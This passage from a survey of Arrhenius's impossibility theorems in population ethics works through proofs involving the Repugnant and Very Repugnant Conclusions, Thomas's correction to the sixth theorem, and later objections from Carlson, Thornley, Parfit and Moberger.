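The theorem numbers here follow the manuscript, because the dissertation's "fifth" and "sixth" theorems are the normative ones. The dissertation's Weak Quality Addition Condition rules out what Thomas calls Repugnant Addition, but the 2011 condition with the same name rules out Very Repugnant Addition.

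### Two short proofs of the Repugnant Conclusion

The first theorem uses the Quantity Condition, which requires that, for any number of people at a positive welfare level, some larger number at the next level down would be at least as good. If we start with ten people at level 100, some larger number at 99 is at least as good, then some even larger number at 98, and so on down to 1. By Egalitarian Dominance, this last population would be better if everyone in it were at 3. A huge population at 3 is therefore better than the ten people at 100. This contradicts the Quality Condition, which requires that at least one population of equally excellent lives be at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living. Someone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion can reply that extra people don't always make up for a loss of quality, even a slight one.

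The second theorem is an exact version of Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox. Dominance Addition requires that adding people with lives worth living while making everyone else better off doesn't make a population worse. Inequality Aversion concerns any three welfare levels, high, middle and low, and any number of people at the high level. It requires that, for some larger number of people at the low level, it would be at least as good for everyone to be at the middle level instead.

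| Population | Who lives in it | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| W | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 |
| X | 10 people at 101, 990 at 1 | 2,000 |
| Y | 1,000 people at 2 | 2,000 |
| Z | 1,000 people at 3 | 3,000 |

Suppose that W is one of the excellent populations that the Quality Condition requires, so that W is at least as good as Z. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Z is better than Y, by Egalitarian Dominance, because everyone in Z is at 3 and everyone in Y is at 2.
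2. Y is at least as good as X, by Inequality Aversion, if 990 people at the low level are enough.
3. W is at least as good as Z, Z is better than Y, and Y is at least as good as X. By transitivity, W is better than X.
4. X contains ten people who are better off than the ten in W, and 990 more with lives worth living. By Dominance Addition, X is not worse than W, which contradicts step 3.

A total utilitarian would choose 990, because in the move from X to Y ten people lose 99 units each and 990 people gain one unit each, so the total stays the same. If we gave extra weight to the worse off by taking the square root of everyone's welfare, 209 people would be enough. Someone who cared less about equality might ask for a million. The theorem requires only that some number is enough, because we can then replace 990 with that number throughout.

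The proof also closes the gap that incomparable populations leave in the informal paradox about three futures. Arrhenius applies transitivity only to "better than" and "at least as good as". Dominance Addition requires only that X isn't worse than W, and the proof derives no further comparison from this. Thomas points out that, with this wording, the other conditions show only that W isn't at least as good as Z. Showing that Z is better than W requires a stronger Dominance Addition, on which X is at least as good as W.

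### Doing without Dominance Addition

Dominance Addition is weaker than the Mere Addition Principle because it applies only when the people who already exist also gain. But it still rules out the view that adding people with poor lives can be bad enough to outweigh those gains. Arrhenius therefore looked for a proof that does not assume Dominance Addition.

Arrhenius had already published a close forerunner of the third theorem in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (1999). He explains there that an earlier theorem of his relied on an egalitarian condition about average welfare, and so assumed that we can measure how much better off one person is than another. It also assumed that all populations are comparable when they differ only in size and welfare. The 1999 theorem makes neither assumption.

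In the dissertation's version, the third theorem replaces Dominance Addition with two conditions. Non-Sadism requires that adding any number of people with positive welfare be at least as good as adding any number with negative welfare. Non-Extreme Priority requires that enough people moving from barely worthwhile lives to excellent ones can make up for one person falling from a barely worthwhile life to a life slightly worse than nothing.

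The proof starts with ten people at 100 and two at 3. Suppose one person's rise from 3 to 100 makes up for another's fall from 3 to -1. By Non-Extreme Priority, eleven people at 100 and one at -1 are then at least as good as the original population. By Non-Sadism, it's at least as good to replace the person at -1 with 1,078 people at 1. If 1,078 is enough people for Inequality Aversion to apply, it's at least as good for all 1,089 people to be at 2. By Egalitarian Dominance, it's better for all of them to be at 3.

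So if two people at 3 already exist, adding 1,087 more at 3 is better than adding ten at 100. The same reasoning works for any number of excellent lives: there is some background population to which adding enough drab lives is better than adding the excellent ones. Thomas calls this result Repugnant Addition.

In the 1999 paper, Arrhenius also names a theory that fails each of his five conditions and meets the other four, though he leaves most of the checking to the reader:

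| Theory | The one condition it fails |
|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | The ban on Repugnant Addition |
| Maximax, which looks only at the best off | Inequality Aversion |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | Non-Sadism |
| Maximin, which looks only at the worst off | Non-Extreme Priority |
| All populations are equally good | Egalitarian Dominance |

None of the five conditions therefore follows from the others, and we can escape the contradiction by giving up any one of them.

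### How Non-Elitism replaces Inequality Aversion

The fourth theorem is aimed at people who, like Carlson, accept some instances of the Sadistic Conclusion. It uses a weaker condition, Weak Non-Sadism, which Arrhenius wrote in response to Carlson. The bad lives in this condition may be many and terrible, so he needs stronger conditions elsewhere to trade such lives against excellent ones.

One of these is General Non-Extreme Priority. Suppose we can either raise one person by a slight step, from any level, or raise many people from lives barely worth living to excellent ones. The condition requires that, for some number of people, raising the many be at least as good. If a slight step is one unit, a fall from 3 to -50 consists of 53 slight steps. If raising ten people to excellent lives makes up for each step, raising 530 makes up for the whole fall. Thomas notes that some of Arrhenius's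 informal statements let the required number depend on who else exists, and that the proofs fail on that reading.

The other is Non-Elitism. It requires that one person's slight loss never matter more than the gains of enough worse-off people, if they all end up at the same level. This has to hold whatever other people exist, as long as their welfare lies between that of the best-off and worst-off people in the trade. Non-Elitism is easier to accept than Inequality Aversion, which requires well-off people to lose almost everything at once.

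Inequality Aversion nevertheless follows from it. Suppose ten people's gains are always enough to make up for one person dropping one level, and that one person is at 4 and everyone else is at 1. The first trade lowers that person to 3 and raises ten others to 3, so eleven people are now at 3. Each of those eleven can then be lowered to 2 by raising ten more people from 1 to 2, which leaves 121 people at 2.

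Each step down multiplies the number of people by eleven. Bringing one person from 100 to 2 this way takes 98 steps and more than 10¹⁰² people. That is far more than a total utilitarian would require, but the proof only needs the number to be finite.

### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

The first four theorems do not trouble total utilitarians, who already accept the Repugnant Conclusion. In *The very repugnant conclusion*, Arrhenius (2003) therefore replaced the ban on that conclusion with a ban on a worse one, the Very Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that, for any population of equally excellent lives and any number of lives with very negative welfare, there is a better population made up of those terrible lives and enough lives barely worth living.

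Total utilitarianism implies this conclusion too. Suppose a billion people live at welfare level 100, for a total of 100 billion. A billion people at -100 together with 201 billion at 1 have a higher total, 101 billion. But someone who gives suffering more weight than happiness could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and reject this one.

Its derivation in the fifth theorem starts with a group of people with excellent lives. Dominance Addition lets us make these people slightly better off and add a vast number of people at level 1. By General Non-Extreme Priority, we can then move any number of the added people into torment if we raise enough of the others to excellent lives. Finally, General Non-Elitism, which is Non-Elitism without the limit on who else may exist, lets us lower everyone with an excellent life to level 3 while raising the remaining people from level 1 to level 3. The resulting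 population has the chosen number of people in torment and an enormous number at level 3, and it is better than the one we started with.

In the 2011 paper, Arrhenius admits that this proof relied on "one controversial principle", since Dominance Addition is a version of the Mere Addition Principle. The sixth theorem removes it. Arrhenius (2009), in *One more axiological impossibility theorem*, published it first, and the 2011 paper is a revised and expanded version. He claims there that its conditions are weaker and more compelling than those of any other theorem he knows of. In plain words, the five conditions are:

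- **Egalitarian Dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, it is better.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority:** a slight gain for one person never matters more than raising enough others from barely worthwhile lives to excellent ones.
- **Non-Elitism:** a slight loss for one person never matters more than raising enough worse-off people to the level where that person ends up.
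- **Weak Non-Sadism:** there is some number of bad lives, at some level, that it is never better to add than any number of lives worth living.
- **Weak Quality Addition:** whoever else exists, there is some group of excellent lives, and some group of terrible ones, such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones along with any number of lives barely worth living.

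The proof starts like that of the fourth theorem, with a background of people at 3 and a group of excellent lives. We lower part of the background to the terrible level in Weak Non-Sadism and raise enough of the rest to excellence. Weak Non-Sadism then lets us replace the people we lowered with as many people at 1 as we like. Non-Elitism lets us lower everyone with an excellent life to 2 while raising enough of the people at 1 to 2. Putting everyone at 3 is better still, by Egalitarian Dominance. So adding a vast number of people at 3 to the background is better than adding the excellent lives.

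The sixth theorem concerns terrible lives as well as drab ones, so we now reintroduce suffering. Starting from the vast population at 3, we lower some people into torment and raise enough others to excellence. General Non-Extreme Priority implies that the resulting population is at least as good as the original.

### Thomas's correction

Thomas found a mistake in this last part. Arrhenius claimed to show that a single background population makes the repugnant ranking true for any number of terrible lives, however bad. But the background has to include the people we raise to excellence in the final move, and the number of them we need depends on how many others suffer and how badly, so the background varies too.

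The slip is visible in the 2011 proof. Arrhenius chooses the excellent lives and the terrible lives to suit a particular background, then applies the Weak Quality Addition Condition to that background plus some further excellent lives. He can't simply start from the larger background, because it may require different terrible lives, which would change how many further excellent lives he needs.

Thomas's repaired theorem shows that, for any number of people at any negative welfare level, there is some background population with the following property. However many excellent lives we might add to this background, it would be better to add the people with negative welfare and enough lives barely worth living instead. The background may depend on how many people suffer and how badly off they are, but not on the number of excellent lives.

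So the first four conditions conflict with a slightly stronger ban than the one Arrhenius stated. His ban lets us choose a different group of terrible lives for each background, while the ban in the repaired theorem requires the same group to work for every background. Thomas thinks his conclusion is "not much less 'repugnant'" than the original, but he adds that the difference is hard to grasp. That also makes it hard to say how much intuitive support the theorem has lost. It would be odd to accept Arrhenius's ban and reject the stronger one, but Thomas's proof doesn't rule that position out.

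Arrhenius doesn't appear to have published a reply. Thomas's note came after the 2012 and 2013 drafts, so a newer draft may contain a repair.

### From "better" to "wrong to choose"

All six theorems assume that "at least as good as" is transitive, and one could respond by denying this. Arrhenius answers that most of the conditions are nearly as plausible with "better" in place of "at least as good". The populations in a proof would then form a circle in which each is worse than another. If we ought always to choose an outcome at least as good as every alternative, every choice among these populations would be wrong.

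A more radical response is to stop ranking outcomes and say only which choices are right or wrong. David Boonin-Vail suggested that the paradox about what we ought to do can be solved even though the paradox about goodness cannot, and that the paradox about goodness would then lose its moral importance. Arrhenius (2004) takes up the same question in *The paradoxes of future generations and normative theory*.

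This response looks promising because whether a choice is wrong can depend on what else we could do. Gregory Kavka proposed a kind of transitivity for permissible choices. If P is permissible when the only alternative is Q, and Q is permissible when the only alternative is R, then P should be permissible when all three are available. Parfit gave a counterexample. If a woman's only options are to have a child with a mild handicap or to have no child, either may be permissible. If she could also have the same child without the handicap, it may be wrong to have the child with it, even though having no child is still permissible.

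In the dissertation, Arrhenius accepts the counterexample and writes conditions that don't need Kavka's principle. Each concerns options available in the same situation. Normative Egalitarian Dominance makes it wrong to choose a population if an equally large one is available in which everyone is equally well off and better off than anyone in the first. Under the other conditions, if one option is wrong, so is another. He illustrates this with two friends, Krister and Erik, who equally need your help in their gardens next Sunday. If it would be wrong to help Krister, perhaps because you promised to help your aunt that day, it would also be wrong to help Erik.

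He also requires that it always be logically possible to avoid acting wrongly. The dissertation's "fifth" theorem shows that no morality can meet this requirement along with the normative versions of the conditions in the second theorem. Suppose we have to choose among W, X, Y and Z from the earlier table:

1. Choosing Y is wrong, because Z has the same number of people and all of them are better off.
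2. If choosing Y is wrong, so is choosing X, by Normative Inequality Aversion.
3. If choosing X is wrong, so is choosing W, by Normative Dominance Addition.
4. If choosing W is wrong, so is choosing Z, by the Normative Quality Condition.

Every option is wrong, and the proof doesn't require ranking the outcomes or assuming transitivity. One could accept that such dilemmas exist, but Arrhenius finds little comfort in a morality that nobody could satisfy.

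Step 3 is open to an objection based on Parfit's own example. Suppose that having the child with the handicap would also make everyone else slightly better off. Having that child could still be wrong, because the woman could have had the same child without the handicap, yet having no child seems permissible. Normative Dominance Addition implies that having no child would then be wrong too. Similarly, choosing X might be wrong because the 990 people at 1 could have been at 3, but this is no objection to choosing W, in which they don't exist.

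The dissertation's "sixth" theorem avoids this objection. It is the normative version of the third theorem, so it replaces Normative Dominance Addition with Normative Non-Sadism and Normative Non-Extreme Priority. Normative Non-Sadism requires that if it is wrong to add people with lives worth living, it is also wrong to add people with lives worse than nothing. Parfit's example gives no reason to doubt this condition, since the condition doesn't involve the option of having no child. Arrhenius says one can construct normative versions of the first and fourth theorems in the same way, and in 2011 he says the same of the sixth axiological theorem.

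## Objections and replies since the drafts circulated

Erik Carlson found that without one of the framework's background assumptions, a simple theory meets all five conditions of the sixth theorem. Most others who try to escape the theorems reject one of the conditions instead. Carlson drafted his paper in January 2015, and it came out in 2022 in the *Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*, which Arrhenius co-edited. Teruji Thomas had independently reached much the same objection, which Carlson learned of only when his draft was almost complete.

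### Are there gaps between levels of welfare?

The theorems assume that welfare levels are fine-grained, so that finitely many slight steps lead from any level to any other. The proofs apply conditions such as Non-Elitism one step at a time. If a step down is large, the condition is no longer compelling at that step, so the proof cannot continue.

Arrhenius's defence of the assumption covers only the case where finitely many levels lie between any two and the case where there is always another level in between. Carlson replies that there are other cases. If we describe each level by two whole numbers and compare the first numbers before the second, as a dictionary orders words, every level has a next one up and a next one down. But infinitely many levels, (1, 2), (1, 3), (1, 4) and so on, lie between (1, 1) and (2, 1), so someone who climbed one level at a time from (1, 1) would never reach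 (2, 1).

Many philosophers have held views of welfare that seem to have gaps like this. Parfit thought that a century of ecstasy would be better for him than an eternity of muzak and potatoes, even though each drab day would be worth something. Thornley, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*, uses a case from Roger Crisp. A soul waiting to be born can choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster that feels mild pleasure and lives as long as the soul likes. Many of us would choose Haydn's life however long the oyster's was. Thornley notes that this doesn't prove there is a gap, because slight improvements of some other kind might eventually make the oyster's life as good as Haydn's. There would be a gap if, for example, the oyster first had to become capable of love and gaining that capacity could never be a slight change.

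Carlson also describes a view on which no single good is superior to the rest. Perhaps an excellent life must contain most of the goods on a list that includes friendship, knowledge and freedom. We can always improve an impoverished life slightly by adding more of what it already contains, but to make it excellent we have to add a new kind of good, which may never be a slight improvement.

### A theory that meets the conditions

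In Carlson's counterexample, each life has a pair of numbers, one for higher goods and one for lower goods. The life with more of the higher goods is better, and lower goods only break ties. A difference between two lives is slight only if they have the same amount of higher goods. To compare populations, we add up the two kinds of goods separately and rank the totals in the same way. Thornley calls this theory Lexical Totalism.

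Suppose that a life is excellent if its first number is at least 5 and terrible if its first number is -5 or less.

| Condition | Why the theory satisfies it |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | If two populations are the same size and every life in one is better than every life in the other, its total is higher |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | A slight gain for one person adds (0, 1); raising another from (0, 1) to (5, 0) adds (5, -1), which is more |
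| Non-Elitism | Lowering one person from (5, 10) to (5, 9) costs (0, 1); raising another from (5, 8) to (5, 9) makes up for it |
| Weak Non-Sadism | Adding good lives always raises the total, and adding bad lives always lowers it |
| Weak Quality Addition | An excellent life adds (5, 0); a terrible life and a million drab ones add (-5, 1,000,000), which makes things worse |

Arrhenius's proof no longer works, because repeatedly applying Non-Elitism can lower someone from (5, 10) to (5, 9), then to (5, 8) and eventually to (5, -1,000), but never to (0, 3).

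The theory also meets the conditions of the first, fourth and fifth theorems, but not those of the second and third, because it violates Inequality Aversion. If ten people are at (5, 0) and any number are at (0, 1), moving everyone to (0, 2) loses 50 units of higher goods and gains only lower ones. Carlson doesn't think this counts against the theory. If the difference between (0, 1) and (0, 2) is one second of mild pleasure, it is far from obvious that giving that second to enough people could make up for the loss of ten excellent lives. Arrhenius had defended Inequality Aversion by deriving it from Non-Elitism, but the derivation also assumes that welfare is fine-grained.

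In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Arrhenius explains why he finds the assumption hard to deny. The steps can differ in kind and size. We can make a life slightly worse by adding a minor pain or shortening it by a minute. Haydn lived for 77 years, or about 40 million minutes. If we shorten his life one minute at a time, we eventually reach a life no better than the oyster's, so anyone who believes in a gap must say that at least one of those minutes makes more than a slight difference.

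Thornley reports Jacob Nebel's reply that meaning may come in degrees, but welfare could depend mostly on whether a life is meaningful at all. A meaningful life would then never be only slightly better than one that isn't meaningful. The point where lives become meaningful may be vague, but many good moral principles contain vague terms, such as "informed consent".

Carlson admits that it is perhaps not very plausible that the smallest amount of a higher good outranks any amount of a lower one. He offers the theory as a toy example, which is enough to show that the theorems depend on the assumption, but not that the assumption is false.

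### Thornley's theorems about risk

Thornley replies that even if welfare changes in jumps, the risk of a jump can grow in tiny steps. Suppose someone could fall from a life with autonomy to a life of mere sensual pleasure. A believer in higher goods can deny that slightly more pleasure for others could ever make up for this fall. But Thornley's versions of Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority require only that some increase in the risk of the fall be small enough for other people's gains to make up for it.

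The increase could be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If a coin landed heads with that probability and we had flipped it a billion times a second since the Big Bang, the chance that we would have seen even one head would be below 10⁻⁷³.

But these tiny risks add up. Suppose an increase of one in a thousand in one person's risk of falling is small enough for ten people's gains to make up for it. After a thousand such trades, one person is certain to fall and 10,000 people have gained. By transitivity, this outcome is at least as good as the original one. The original Non-Elitism condition therefore holds even across the gap, and Arrhenius's proof works. Thornley repairs all six theorems this way, and in the second and third he replaces Inequality Aversion with the risky version of Non-Elitism.

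In place of the old assumption, he needs new premises that the ranking covers risky options as well as populations and is transitive among them. The risky conditions are also a little stronger than they first sound, because the same increase in risk and the same number of gainers must be enough whatever the initial risk, from zero to just short of certainty.

Lexical Totalism fails these conditions. If we weight goods by their probability, a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of losing five units of higher goods is still an expected loss of higher goods, so it outweighs any amount of pleasure for any number of people. A defender could consistently accept this, but almost everything we do slightly changes the chance that somebody gains or loses a higher good, so lower goods would hardly ever affect what she ought to do. She could also say that her theory covers only populations, not risky options. Thornley answers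 that every real choice is risky, so such a theory could never guide a real choice.

Arrhenius has answered Carlson and Thomas only briefly. In a footnote to *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) say that the objection fails for several reasons and give one. They argue that lotteries can make lives better or worse, and that a small enough change in the probabilities makes the difference in value as small as we like. A believer in higher goods would deny this, since she thinks even a tiny chance of losing a higher good matters more than any amount of lower goods. The footnote gives her no reason to reconsider, although Thornley's conditions do.

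### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer have defended the Repugnant Conclusion, and in 2021 a group of 29 authors declared that an adequate theory need not avoid it. In *Impossible Ethics*, Moberger (2024) shows how to argue for this from the third theorem. The theorem's five conditions can't all be true, so four of them entail that the fifth, which rules out Repugnant Addition, is false. This argument is persuasive if we are more confident in the four conditions together than in the fifth.

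Arrhenius's main answer is that people who accept the Repugnant Conclusion must still deal with the Very Repugnant Conclusion, on which enough drab lives can also make up for any number of terrible ones. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2019), in *Population Ethics under Risk*, add a problem for total utilitarians who rank risky options by expected total welfare. Suppose we must choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. The certain outcome is a billion people at welfare 100, a total of 100 billion. The gamble has a 99 percent chance of a billion people at -100 and a 1 percent chance of 20 trillion people at 1. Its expected total is -99 billion plus 200 billion, or 101 billion. These utilitarians must therefore prefer the gamble, even though it will almost certainly produce a billion miserable lives.

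Average utilitarians have a similar problem. They would give up a guaranteed future at welfare 100 for a 1 percent chance of one at 10,000, even with a 99 percent chance of ending up with a vast population at welfare 1. They can avoid this only if there is a limit to how good a life can be.

Budolfson and Spears argue that the Repugnant Conclusion matters less for both theory and policy than people have supposed. One of their arguments about policy is that plausible axiologies probably agree on climate policy. They also make this argument with Arrhenius in *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics?* (2021).

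### Do the theorems concern only utilitarians?

People with little sympathy for utilitarianism may think they can ignore the theorems. Arrhenius replies in the 2017 précis that the theorems apply to every theory on which welfare matters at least when nothing else is at stake. He gives the same answer about the Repugnant Conclusion.

In *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, Arrhenius (2022) argues that people who think some acts, such as breaking a promise, are wrong whatever their consequences also need a consistent ranking of outcomes. When none of the available acts is of that kind, many of these people would choose the act with the best outcome. Arrhenius admits that this assumes their rules against such acts don't concern how many people there will be and how well off they are, and he calls the assumption questionable. For example, if we had a right not to be born into a drab life,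 the cases in the theorems would involve rights.

### Letting populations be incomparable

Parfit hoped to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by making comparisons of value less precise. Einstein and Bach may be "imprecisely equally" great, Parfit's term for cases where neither is greater but they aren't exactly equal. This relation isn't transitive. Einstein may be imprecisely as great as Mozart, and Mozart as Bohr, even if Einstein is greater than Bohr. Similarly, in a series of ever larger populations with ever lower welfare, each could be imprecisely as good as the one before, while the first is better than the last.

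Parfit first thought that populations were hard to compare because they differed in size. Arrhenius wrote a critical reply for the same issue of *Theoria*, but Parfit responded by changing his view at the last minute, which Arrhenius says "completely wrongfooted me". Parfit's new explanation was that two values conflict. As we move down the series, total welfare increases, but people lose more and more of the best things in life, such as art, science and deep love.

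The theorems already allow incomparable populations, so Parfit still had to reject one of the conditions. For example, he rejected Inequality Aversion, the condition that enough gains for the worse off make an equal population at least as good as an unequal one. In *Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Arrhenius objects that a life can be barely worth living and still contain the best things, for instance if someone has sixty splendid years and then twenty of horrible suffering. Parfit called a population of such people Roller-Coaster Z. Since these people have lost none of the best things in life, Parfit's explanation gives no reason to think that imprecision blocks the argument for this version of the Repugnant Conclusion.

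Anyone who accepts the roller-coaster version of the Repugnant Conclusion also has to accept the version with muzak and potatoes, though Parfit might have accepted only the first. We can imagine a population of drab lives that is as large as Roller-Coaster Z and in which everyone is slightly better off. By Egalitarian Dominance, the drab population is better than Roller-Coaster Z.

Arrhenius also replaces Inequality Aversion with Non-Elitism, so that nobody loses more than slightly at each step. Even if it were unclear whether one person's gain makes up for another's slight loss, he thinks it should become clear once enough people gain. He says a complete answer to Parfit would have to examine more closely whether welfare is fine-grained, which he leaves for another time.

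Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz developed Parfit's idea by allowing degrees of incomparability. They think there can be several permissible ways to rank two populations. If nearly all of them put the second above the first, the second is "almost better". This could explain why the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion is so tempting. Each population in the series is almost better than the one before, and we mistake "almost better" for "better".

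Arrhenius and Stefánsson consider this an improvement on Parfit but have two objections. The first is that if all permissible rankings except one favour an option, perhaps we ought to choose it. We could then restate the argument in terms of what we ought to choose, and incomparability wouldn't block it.

The second objection starts from a different argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. We make everyone in a population better off and add people with good but somewhat worse lives, then equalise welfare at a level slightly below the original one, and repeat. To resist this argument by appealing to incomparability, Hájek and Rabinowicz would have to let inequality count very heavily against a population. We might then be unable to say that a population with half its people at welfare level 11 and half at 100 is better than an equally large one with everyone at 10. This is hard to accept, because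 everyone in the unequal population is better off than anyone in the equal one.

### Giving up transitivity

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have suggested that the paradoxes show that "better than" isn't transitive. We could then keep all our judgements about pairs of populations, even when they form a cycle. But as Arrhenius had already pointed out in the dissertation, every choice in the cycle may then be wrong.

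In *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, Arrhenius considers two ways to live with this. We could accept that some situations are moral dilemmas and try not to get into them. Arrhenius finds this interesting but remains sceptical of such dilemmas. Alternatively, we could say that an act is wrong only if some other available act is right. No act in the circle would then be right or wrong, so we would have no moral guidance.

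Arrhenius also argues that the problem doesn't depend on transitivity. As in his dissertation, he states the conditions in terms of which choices are wrong and derives a contradiction. He adds that this lets us prove the theorems about goodness without assuming that "better than" is transitive. He illustrates the method with a simple version of the Mere Addition Paradox and says it also works for the theorems with weaker conditions.

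### Scepticism about moral beliefs

If none of these escapes works, some of our most carefully considered moral beliefs contradict one another. Arrhenius has long been interested in what would follow. In 2012, 13 years before his 2025 talk at McGill, he gave two talks on "Population Meta-Ethics" and published an Italian article on the subject, according to the Institute for Futures Studies.

Moberger quotes the manuscript's discussion of the question from a June 2018 version, which is later than the drafts Carlson and Grill used. This version still has the informal wording of Weak Quality Addition that Thomas had found too weak for the proof.

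The sceptical argument in the manuscript starts from the claim that we have scrutinised the adequacy conditions as carefully as anyone could ask. The theorems show that at least one of these conditions is false. So we can't trust even moral intuitions formed under ideal circumstances, and we have less reason to trust those formed under less ideal ones. The theorems therefore "throw a shadow of doubt over all of our considered moral beliefs". Arrhenius raises this as a serious worry but doesn't endorse it. He also notes that similar reasoning might lead to scepticism about the rest of philosophy.

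The manuscript also suggests that the theorems might support non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes or emotions rather than beliefs. Two contradictory beliefs can't both be true, whereas conflicting attitudes are a problem mainly because we can't act on all of them. We will probably never face the choices described in the theorems, so Arrhenius says that non-cognitivists might be "justified in worrying less".

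Moberger answers the sceptical argument by comparing two cases. If we discovered that 1 + 1 = 2 contradicts 2 + 2 = 4, we would have no idea what had gone wrong and would stop trusting our sense of arithmetic. In a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner, we can be extremely confident that any given ticket will lose, even though we know that these predictions can't all be right. This doesn't make us bad at predicting which tickets will lose, because we knew from the start that our evidence about each ticket was inconclusive.

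Moberger thinks the adequacy conditions are more like the lottery predictions. Each condition is a claim about all possible populations, so it could be false because of a few strange cases and still be nearly true, as Newton's mechanics was. The failure of Newton's theory doesn't make us doubt that we can tell whether apples fall, and a false principle about populations likewise gives us little reason to distrust our judgements about particular populations.

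The conditions also aren't equally compelling. Total utilitarians reject the ban on Repugnant Addition, and learning that it was false would baffle us less than learning that 2 + 2 doesn't equal 4.

The lottery comparison is weaker when we apply it to the conditions themselves. If one of five equally plausible conditions is false, the right comparison is with a lottery of five tickets, and we should be only about 80 percent confident in each condition. The comparison also does little to help us find a theory, because a complete population axiology has to violate some particular condition, whereas we can believe that each ticket will lose without saying which one will win. Moberger gives us good reason to keep trusting most of our moral judgements, but he doesn't claim to have settled which condition is false.

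He also points out that philosophy is full of such conflicts. For example, it is hard to see how we could have free will if either the past or chance determines everything we do. Yet we seem to be responsible for some of our actions, and responsibility seems to require free will. Philosophers who work on this problem don't usually conclude that their intuitions are worthless. Moberger makes a similar point about non-cognitivism. Many philosophical puzzles have little to do with daily life, but we don't conclude from this that philosophical claims merely express attitudes. Wanting to worry less about the theorems doesn't make non-cognitivism true.

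Christopher Cowie argues that the conditions of the sixth theorem are built into the concept of goodness, so the concept is incoherent, like that of a round square, and nothing is good. Moberger replies that average and total utilitarians each reject one of these conditions and, even if they are wrong, don't seem to misunderstand the word "good".

Simon Knutsson (2024) rejects the idea that population ethics is especially difficult and thinks that philosophers published largely correct answers long ago. If he's right about some complete and transitive ranking, any condition it violates is false, however compelling it seems. The theorems are compatible with this, since they show that at least one condition on each list must be rejected but not which one.
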